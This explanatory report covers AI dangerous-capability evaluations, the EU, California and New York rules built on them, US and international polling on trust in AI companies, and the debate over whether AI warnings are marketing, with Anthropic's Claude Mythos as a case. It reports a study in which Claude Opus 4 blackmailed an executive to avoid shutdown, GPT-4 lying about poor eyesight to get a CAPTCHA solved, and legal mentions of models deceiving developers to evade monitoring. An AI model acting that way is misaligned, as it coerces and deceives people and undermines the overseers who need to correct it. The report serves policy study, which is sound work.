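# Public distrust of AI benchmarks and the legitimacy of regulation based on AI evaluations

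## What are dangerous-capability evaluations, and which rules depend on them?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. AI companies have published results of these tests since about 2023, mostly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have since written such testing into law. The companies that sell the models do most of the testing themselves. Many people distrust those companies, and some politicians and researchers regard their warnings as marketing, so it is unclear whether a government can use the results to justify rules.

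Strictly, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models, though news reports tend to use the word for any AI test. A typical benchmark is MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. It has close to 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from professional law to high-school chemistry, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. A high MMLU score doesn't raise safety concerns or trigger safeguards.

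Cybench, from Andy Zhang and colleagues (2024), has a similar format. It has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and in each the model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text. The difference is that developers treat a Cybench score as evidence about whether the model could help with a real intrusion, and using a benchmark this way makes it part of a dangerous-capability evaluation.

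Other tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether models would blackmail someone. It gave 16 models the role of an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the assistant down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs.

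### One evaluation from start to finish

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the technical report released with the models in May 2025, describes a trial that shows how the parts of an evaluation fit together.

An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model with people who do not. Anthropic ran one to study the threat from novices who have a basic scientific education and want a biological weapon but lack the expertise to get one. Because no company can let volunteers build a weapon, Anthropic instead gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring one. Some had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model.

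An ordinary released model refuses such requests, which would have hidden what it can do. Anthropic therefore supplied versions without the usual safeguards and trained the participants to get useful answers from them. This kind of effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools or extra training, is called elicitation. Without it, a low score could mean either that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough.

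Graders then marked the plans against a rubric. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42%, and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%. Uplift, the ratio of a group's average score to the internet-only average, was about 1.7 for Sonnet 4 and about 2.5 for Opus 4.

The consequences of such a number depend on a capability threshold, a level of ability set in a law or company policy at which extra safeguards or duties apply. Anthropic had set its own in its safety framework, the published policy in which a company lists the dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. The threshold covered a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction. Because this wording gave no number, the company derived one from a rough estimate of how many people might try, how often they would succeed and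 how many would die. It concluded that an uplift of up to 2.8 was acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

Opus 4's uplift was slightly below the lower line, but the averages had wide margins of 13 points either way for both Opus 4 and the internet-only group. With the Opus 4 group at the bottom of its margin and the internet group at the top, the uplift would be 1.3; with the positions reversed, it would be 6.3. Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and released it under the stricter tier of its policy, with filters to block dangerous conversations about biology and tighter protection against theft of the model. It released Sonnet 4 under the ordinary tier. Anthropic had set this duty for itself, and had also chosen the threat, the task and the threshold.

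### Missed dangers and false alarms

A dangerous-capability evaluation can miss a danger by clearing a model that can do the harm being tested for, or raise a false alarm by flagging a model that cannot. Lowering the threshold for flagging a model reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms, so reducing both requires a better test.

When an evaluation misses a danger, the people harmed are mostly strangers to the company. A false alarm first affects the developer, which delays a product or spends money on safeguards while its rivals do neither, and then users, such as a virologist whose legitimate question is blocked by a filter.

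A company that chooses its own threshold for adding safeguards also chooses how much risk other people carry. If a missed danger costs *M*, a false alarm costs *F*, and *p* is the probability, given the test result, that the model is dangerous, then safeguards are worth having when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). Suppose the harm would come to a billion dollars and the unnecessary safeguards to ten million. Society should then want safeguards once the probability passes about 1%. By the same reasoning, a developer that expects to pay only a tenth of the damage would wait until about 9%. Lawsuits and a ruined reputation close some of that gap, and a conscientious company may use the lower threshold anyway.

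### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra obligations on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks.

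Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign, such as Meta, must show by other means that it complies. Signatories agree to test for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. They define risk tiers by capability and may release a model only if they judge the risk acceptable.

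The developer runs these tests. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one that has already proved safe enough or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The results go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, and the public gets a summary if publishing it would help to assess or reduce the risk.

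Developers don't need a regulator's approval to release a model in Europe. Under the Code, the developer decides whether a bad evaluation result should stop a release. From August 2, 2026, the Commission can also use its powers under the Act to evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and to require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because there is no approval step, these powers will mostly affect models already in use.

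### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies more heavily on the companies. The law, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

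SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so the company decides how much capability is too much. The company also does the testing. It must explain how it uses third parties to assess risks and report how far they took part in assessing each new model, but the law does not require an audit.

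Developers must publish a summary of the assessments and their results by the day they release a model. They may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the reasons and keep the full version for five years. For models used only internally, developers send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from the public records law. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count as one, but only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so developers need not report deception that such a test provokes.

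Under California's SB 53, a bad evaluation result can stop a release only if the developer has promised that it will, because the law gives no official the power to block a model. A developer that releases a model in breach of its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The developer may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore raise a threshold that its model had just crossed and publish the justification afterwards. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about the risk, except those that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith.

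An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone much further. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have required risk assessments and safeguards before release, subject to third-party audit, and banned releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, but in September 2026 he signed two laws that return to the idea of independent audits. Ramos reports in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, while AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence.

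New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 contained a ban, much like SB 1047's, on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that it be changed. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Amendments in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists the same size thresholds as California's, the same requirement that companies write a framework, and nearly the same public report. It lists no power to block a release.

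New York will nonetheless be somewhat stricter. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the confidential summaries on internal use. According to Wiley, the office can also write further rules on reporting and publication. Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and penalties will rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Developers will still choose their own tests and thresholds.

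### Government testing that the Senate did not adopt

Jerry McNerney, the sponsor of SB 813, said in the press release *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was taking the lead because the federal government "is unable or unwilling to do so". Federal testing before release is voluntary. The law firm King & Spalding explains in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* that under Executive Order 14409 companies may hand over certain frontier models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before a planned release. The accord that the White House and AI executives signed in September 2026 also left each company responsible for the safety of its own technology.

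Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed the Secure AI Act, which would require companies to give the federal government access to covered models. King & Spalding notes that the bill would not require government approval before release or make companies fix problems that testers found. The National Security Agency would share guidance, but companies would not have to follow it.

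A second Warner bill was more ambitious. Its main provisions would have created an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department, with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls, and required frontier developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). Government testers would then have had their own evidence about a model before its public release. On September 29, 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

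Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected that Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws. Roll Call reported that he shared the concerns about safety and was working on his own catastrophic-risk bill with the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. There was some support in the Senate for going further than Warner. Two weeks earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had described a draft that would combine a power to block models with an override of state AI laws. Warner told reporters that he would keep pressing for his bill, according to Belmore.

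### Evidence from the companies that the rules bind

In all three jurisdictions, the rules rely mostly on evidence that the regulated companies produce. A developer usually picks the tasks, decides how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities, sets the threshold, and writes the report that officials and the public read. Europe also has outside evaluators and a regulator that can run its own tests. The two American states depend almost entirely on what the company reports and the threat of penalties for false reports.

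California's legislature defended SB 53 partly by arguing that more information about what frontier models can do would benefit public trust. Some of the law's natural supporters doubt that disclosure is enough. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do", and asked for mandatory, independent audits. Ramos quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's auditor registry law, making the same objection: "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." Someone in California who suspects that a company has understated a danger, or exaggerated one for publicity, can read a summary that the company itself wrote and redacted.

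## What do surveys show about public trust in AI companies and their claims?

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, and most also want independent safety standards for those companies. Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,202 US adults from September 24 to 27, 2026, for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Asked how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies, 45% answered "none at all" and 29% "not so much", a total of 74%. Only 3% said "a lot". The poll also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and that 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. The margin of error was 3.5 points.

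The same people answered all three questions, so if 74% distrust the leaders and 86% support the standards, at least 60% do both (74 + 86 − 100). By the same arithmetic, at least 47% distrust the leaders and worry about human survival. A large part of the public, then, distrusts the people who issue the warnings but still takes the danger seriously.

News reports on such polls tend to treat four different beliefs as one. People may distrust AI companies, doubt the answers that AI products give, think AI is dangerous, or disbelieve a particular test result, such as the 2.5-fold uplift in Anthropic's bioweapons trial. A person can hold any of these beliefs without the others. For example, someone could think that Anthropic cares only about profit and still accept the 2.5-fold result, since it led the company to add costly safeguards. Someone else could trust Anthropic entirely but think that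 it designed the test badly.

### The companies and the government

Distrust of AI companies was already high before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults that the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, ran in February. It found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. The overall share didn't change because lack of confidence fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans but rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats.

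The 15-point gap between Pew's 59% and Quinnipiac's 74% might reflect events over the summer, but the questions also differed. Pew asked about companies and Quinnipiac about their leaders, and a person can have some confidence in a company while disliking its leader. The two figures alone don't show how much of the gap is a change of opinion.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of its research with Bentley University, found that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Trust fell most among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. The question covers any business that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets, so respondents may report distrust because they resent an employer's automated hiring software, even if they have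 no opinion of OpenAI or Anthropic.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of US adults were worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (September 23, 2026).

The best material on why people trust or distrust AI companies is a set of interviews YouGov ran in April 2026. An AI interviewer asked members of YouGov's panel what they would tell the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. It completed 1,184 conversations of up to 12 questions each. About a third of participants (32%) brought up corporate responsibility, mostly in negative terms. One woman wanted the companies kept out of rule-making altogether: "I do not trust them to make decisions not influenced by profits." According to YouGov's summary, people wanted AI to earn trust "through proof rather than hype".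 The participants had all chosen to chat with an AI interviewer, and YouGov warns that they don't represent the country. The study leaves out people who refuse to talk to a chatbot, who might be the most distrustful.

Most Americans also lack confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 67% had little or no confidence, up from 62% in 2024. That share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so many people were probably judging the administration in office rather than the state's ability to regulate.

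Most Americans still want more AI regulation. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 68% of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July 2026 said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% said it had done too much. Among Democrats, 80% said it had done too little, as did 58% of Republicans.

This makes the word "independent" in Quinnipiac's question important, but it is vague because Quinnipiac didn't tell respondents who would write the standards or check that companies met them. Some of the 86% may have pictured a federal agency, others a university laboratory or a private auditor, and some might object to one another's choice. Annenberg's spring round asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI, and 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states,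 and a third weren't sure. That question was about regulation in general, so the answers don't show whom people would trust to test a model.

### The products

Most Americans have limited trust in AI-generated information, even as more of them use AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23, 2026, and found that 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, 49% only some of the time, and 27% hardly ever. These shares had barely changed since April 2025, although the share using AI to research topics they were curious about had risen from 37% to 51%.

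People also distinguish between whether a product works and whose interests it serves. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,519 adults conducted in October 2025. In it, 48.8% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems, which produce text and images, are capable of reliable content, but only 28.9% agreed that these systems operate with the public's best interest in mind. More than half said they had seen an AI give a wrong answer that sounded real.

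Experiences like that could either weaken or strengthen people's belief that AI is dangerous. A person whose chatbot invents court cases may doubt that a similar system could help anyone make a pathogen, or may conclude that something so unreliable shouldn't be near a power grid. Both reactions are reasonable, which is one reason not to read distrust of AI's answers as either scepticism or alarm about its dangers.

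### The danger

How many Americans think AI could end humanity depends heavily on how a pollster asks. Three surveys from 2026 give three very different answers:

- 73% were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, in Quinnipiac's September poll.
- 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The news outlet Politico commissioned this poll, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the breakdown: 17% "almost certain", 20% a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.
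- 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, as Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

Much of the difference comes from what respondents were agreeing to. A person can worry about something that has a 5% chance of happening, and call it a moderate risk, while saying it is unlikely. Counting only the people in the Politico poll who said "significant" or "almost certain" lowers the 63% to 37%. Jain's survey also covered 3,008 registered voters rather than all adults, and ran from May 29 to June 3, before the Hugging Face hack.

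Jain also reports that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, which is a reason to treat the larger percentages with caution. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but still didn't rank AI among their top two issues. They may not hold the belief firmly, or they may think their vote can't change the outcome.

In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Companies and governments test for both dangers. But much of the general unease about AI has little to do with catastrophe. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in a June survey of 3,488 adults, 71% expected AI to leave the country with fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

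Several pollsters have repeated their questions about harm and regulation, which allows a rough check on whether the events of 2026 changed minds.

| Question | Source | Earlier results | Latest result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
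| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | McClain and Park | 37% (2021), 52% (2023), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | International Business Times | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |

Opinion of AI had worsened well before the most alarming news arrived, and the surveys show little sign of a sudden turn in the summer. The share expecting personal harm was, if anything, slightly lower in September than in March. Annenberg's three-point rise could still be due to chance, even though Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the same people in both rounds. Pew's measure of concern jumped between 2022 and 2023 and has barely changed since, except among adults under 30, where it rose from 39% in 2024 to 55%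 in 2026.

### Outside the United States

Americans were more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked the same question (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*).

The largest international study is *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG. They surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems and 70% thought regulation necessary. Willingness to trust was lower in advanced economies (39%) than in emerging ones (57%). These figures are about AI systems, so they are comparable to Quinnipiac's 21% for AI-generated information but not to its 74% for company leaders.

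British opinion looks closer to American opinion. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two London research bodies, surveyed about 3,500 people for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Of these, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the institutes' previous survey. Nearly nine in ten thought it was important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of a product that poses a risk of serious harm.

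### Wording and sponsors

Support for halting AI development depends on how many options a poll offers. The Politico poll in effect offered two: AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, or development should continue because of the benefits. Respondents preferred the pause by 48% to 31%. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News, in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), similarly summarized its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Many of the 48% who chose a pause in the Politico poll would probably have chosen a middle option if there had been one.

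Where pollsters use similar words, their results can be strikingly close. In February, 63% of the people in Gottfried and colleagues' survey said that AI was advancing "too quickly". In October the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked nearly the same thing, and 64% said "too fast", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). (Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% took, so the match isn't perfect.)

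Advocacy groups pay for some of the polling on AI, and they have reasons to ask questions in ways that favour their positions. In August, Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, set out an order of argument for winning people over. It begins with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moves to the Hugging Face hack, then to AI causing catastrophic harm, and finally to a list of rules, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch". A pollster who took respondents through the first three steps before asking about the rules would very likely find more support than one who asked without that lead-in.

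Sponsored surveys are common enough that a reader has to watch for them. The AI Policy Institute, which describes its work as educating policymakers and the public, published *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), its own February poll of 3,969 likely voters in eight states. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults. Just before the November 2026 midterms, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported another study, in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. All of these surveys may have sound samples, but a two-point margin of error covers only chance in who is sampled, not the effect of leading questions or of a sponsor's freedom to withhold unwelcome results.

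Sponsorship can't explain the overall pattern, because polls by Pew, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and AP-NORC, which aren't running campaigns, show it too. Sponsorship matters more for exact percentages and for support for a specific bill or ban.

### Costs and competition with China

Quinnipiac's question about standards included slower AI development as a drawback, and 86% still agreed. But this was a mild drawback, because people who already think AI is moving too fast wouldn't see it as a sacrifice and may even see it as a reason to agree.

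Opponents of regulation most often warn that it could make the US fall behind China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg report on the same Quinnipiac poll, says that 81% thought safety should come before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. Because people answered these questions separately, it is unclear which goal they would put first, as the report points out.

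Ratings from other pollsters suggest that the public puts human control of AI ahead of international competition. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI, and another 34% said it was somewhat important.

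Questions that make people choose between AI safety and US leadership in AI are a better test of their priorities. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% put developing AI safely and responsibly first, while 23% preferred keeping the US in the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority favoured stricter regulation even when it was presented as possibly ceding the American lead to China.

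So support for the principle holds when the question mentions China. It is harder to say whether people would support a particular rule once they knew its drawbacks. Almost nobody objects to "safely and responsibly," and the Reuters/Ipsos question set that phrase against a national lead whose loss would not harm the respondent in any definite way. Someone who learned that a testing requirement would delay a cancer drug by a year, or put a Chinese model into American hospitals, might answer differently.

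Views also differ by party. In the Politico poll, Harris voters preferred a pause to continued development by 58% to 28%. Trump voters, to whom the president and his party answer, were almost evenly split, with 44% preferring a pause and 40% preferring continued development, according to Landymore (2026) in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

### Sincere warnings and promotional ones

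The Politico poll also asked whether AI leaders who warn that the technology could ultimately kill humanity believe what they say. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online from September 13 to 15, 2026, just after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. About half said that the leaders genuinely believe their warnings. Another 26% said that the leaders issue them as marketing, to make their products appear more powerful or important, and about a quarter chose neither answer.

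Suspicion of marketing is therefore a minority view, at least for this kind of warning. Distrust of the leaders themselves is far more common. Quinnipiac put it at 74% in a poll less than two weeks later. Even allowing for the different samples, many Americans must think that these executives are sincere about the danger but untrustworthy in general. The two answers in the Politico poll are also compatible, because an executive can believe a warning and also notice that it impresses investors. Respondents who thought so had to pick one answer or decline to choose.

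Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll · May 2026* (2026) found a similar split in attitudes toward Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI. The firm quoted Musk saying that AI is an existential risk and more dangerous than nuclear warheads. The warning persuaded many respondents, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Several remarked, unprompted, that it was contradictory to warn about AI while building it.

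None of these findings concerns a particular test result. The Politico question was about leaders and the end of humanity, and a person's answer is weak evidence of whether they would believe that a new model can break into a bank's network or help a novice grow a virus. The evidence that the public regards such results as marketing is indirect, consisting of widespread distrust of the people in charge and the 26% figure. To measure this directly, a pollster would have to describe one result, such as the 2.5-fold improvement in the bioweapons planning trial, tell half the sample that the developer ran the test and the other half that a government laboratory did, and ask both halves whether they believe the result.

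## Are warnings about dangerous AI a form of marketing?

Critics who call AI warnings marketing mean different things by it. Some say a warning advertises the product, because it implies that a system powerful enough to wipe out humanity can also do office work well. Some say talk of a distant catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI does now. Others say AI companies want rules that would shut out their rivals. Any of these claims could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

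Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) applies the advertising charge to system cards. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 describes how the model persuaded a gig worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. According to the article, the card left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. The article asks why a company would volunteer such a story, and suggests that it is "the best advertising money can't buy". The question was fair in 2023, but California's SB 53 has since required large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. The mere existence of a frightening report is therefore no longer evidence of a motive, though the way a company tells the story still might be.

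Jones (2026) makes the distraction charge in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article first published by a British protest movement against AI harms. Jones complains that journalists repeat round-number estimates of the chance of extinction without asking for evidence, while everyday harms go unnoticed. The surveys give this only weak support, because the public is still aware of everyday harms. In Pew's June survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country. Lawmakers may be easier to distract. SB 53, for example, deals mainly with catastrophic risk rather than everyday harms such as lost jobs.

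Politicians prefer the charge of regulatory capture, which is that companies want rules that shut out rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On December 2, 2026, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also suggested that the companies might want regulation to "cement their market position". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute suspects nearly the reverse, that executives' talk of danger helps keep regulators away. Both could be true if frightened governments let the companies write the rules. But if a critic treats both new rules and the absence of rules as proof of the same motive, no evidence could refute the charge.

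### GPT-2 and "criti-hype"

The accusation that warnings about dangerous AI are advertising became common in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI published a small version and held back the full one, saying people might use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk. Some researchers accused the company of seeking headlines. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

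GPT-2 looks harmless now, and critics often cite it as the first false alarm. That doesn't show bad faith, since a cautious policy will produce some false alarms, and a company that was honestly unsure what a new kind of model could do might also have released it in stages. But the episode did show that withholding a model could bring far more press coverage than releasing it.

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. He was mostly writing about academics and journalists, who in his view took companies' boasts at face value and turned them into warnings. For example, a professor who says that an app controls its users' minds has accepted the app maker's claim about how well it works. Jones instead uses the word for the companies' own "hyperbolic self-criticism". Vinsel's version needs no scheming by a company, because critics advertise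 its product for free.

### Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the most useful case for testing whether such warnings are marketing, because outsiders later checked some of Anthropic's claims about it. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, and said it would not make it generally available. Instead, it gave selected companies and open-source developers access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before similar models spread.

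*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) describes how Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic tested the model. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and told the model to find a security flaw. Many copies worked in parallel on different files. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention. They focused on zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws, because a model can't have memorised those from its training data.

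Carlini and colleagues report that the model found zero-days, or previously unknown vulnerabilities, in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000 in total.

An attacker needs both a flaw and an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to do something forbidden. The largest improvement Carlini and colleagues reported was in writing exploits. They gave Mythos Preview flaws in the Firefox browser that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

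Anthropic also reported thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. Over 99% of all the flaws had no patch yet, so it withheld the details and admitted that this made some claims "difficult to verify". It published digital fingerprints of some of the withheld reports, which would let outsiders later confirm that it had the reports at the time.

### The objections

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic gave no comparison with existing security tools and no false-positive rate, which measures how often the model reports flaws that aren't there. That rate is essential because a program that flagged every line of code would find every flaw but be useless. In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Khlaaf also says that withholding the model serves the company's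 safety-first image while keeping experts from validating its claims. Another commentator quoted there thought the claims "appear to be substantial".

Khlaaf was mostly right about the missing numbers. Carlini and colleagues said they had found no false positives in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, because a checking tool confirms whether a reported memory error really happens. Security contractors they hired also reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. But these figures are for reports that had already been through some filtering. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, calls the 198 reviews "impressive, but incomplete" because they don't show how many false alarms the unfiltered output contained. Anthropic also compared the model mainly with its own earlier models.

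Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of "thousands" of severe flaws rested on those 198 reviews. How the reports were selected is a bigger problem than how many there were. If the 198 had been drawn at random, the 89% would have a margin of error of only about four points. But Anthropic sent the flaws that looked most severe to its human reviewers first, so the model's ratings may be less accurate for the thousands that nobody has reviewed.

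Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, gave three objections the day after the announcement in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He wrote that the test had been run with sandboxing switched off, which normally confines a program so that a break-in does limited damage. He added that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote. He doubted the warning's urgency, but still took the demonstration as proof that society needed to get its "regulatory and technical house in order".

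In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport builds on these points. He notes that GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known flaws tested in a 2024 study, and that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding over 500 zero-days. On one well-known cybersecurity benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, which Newport considers only solid progress.

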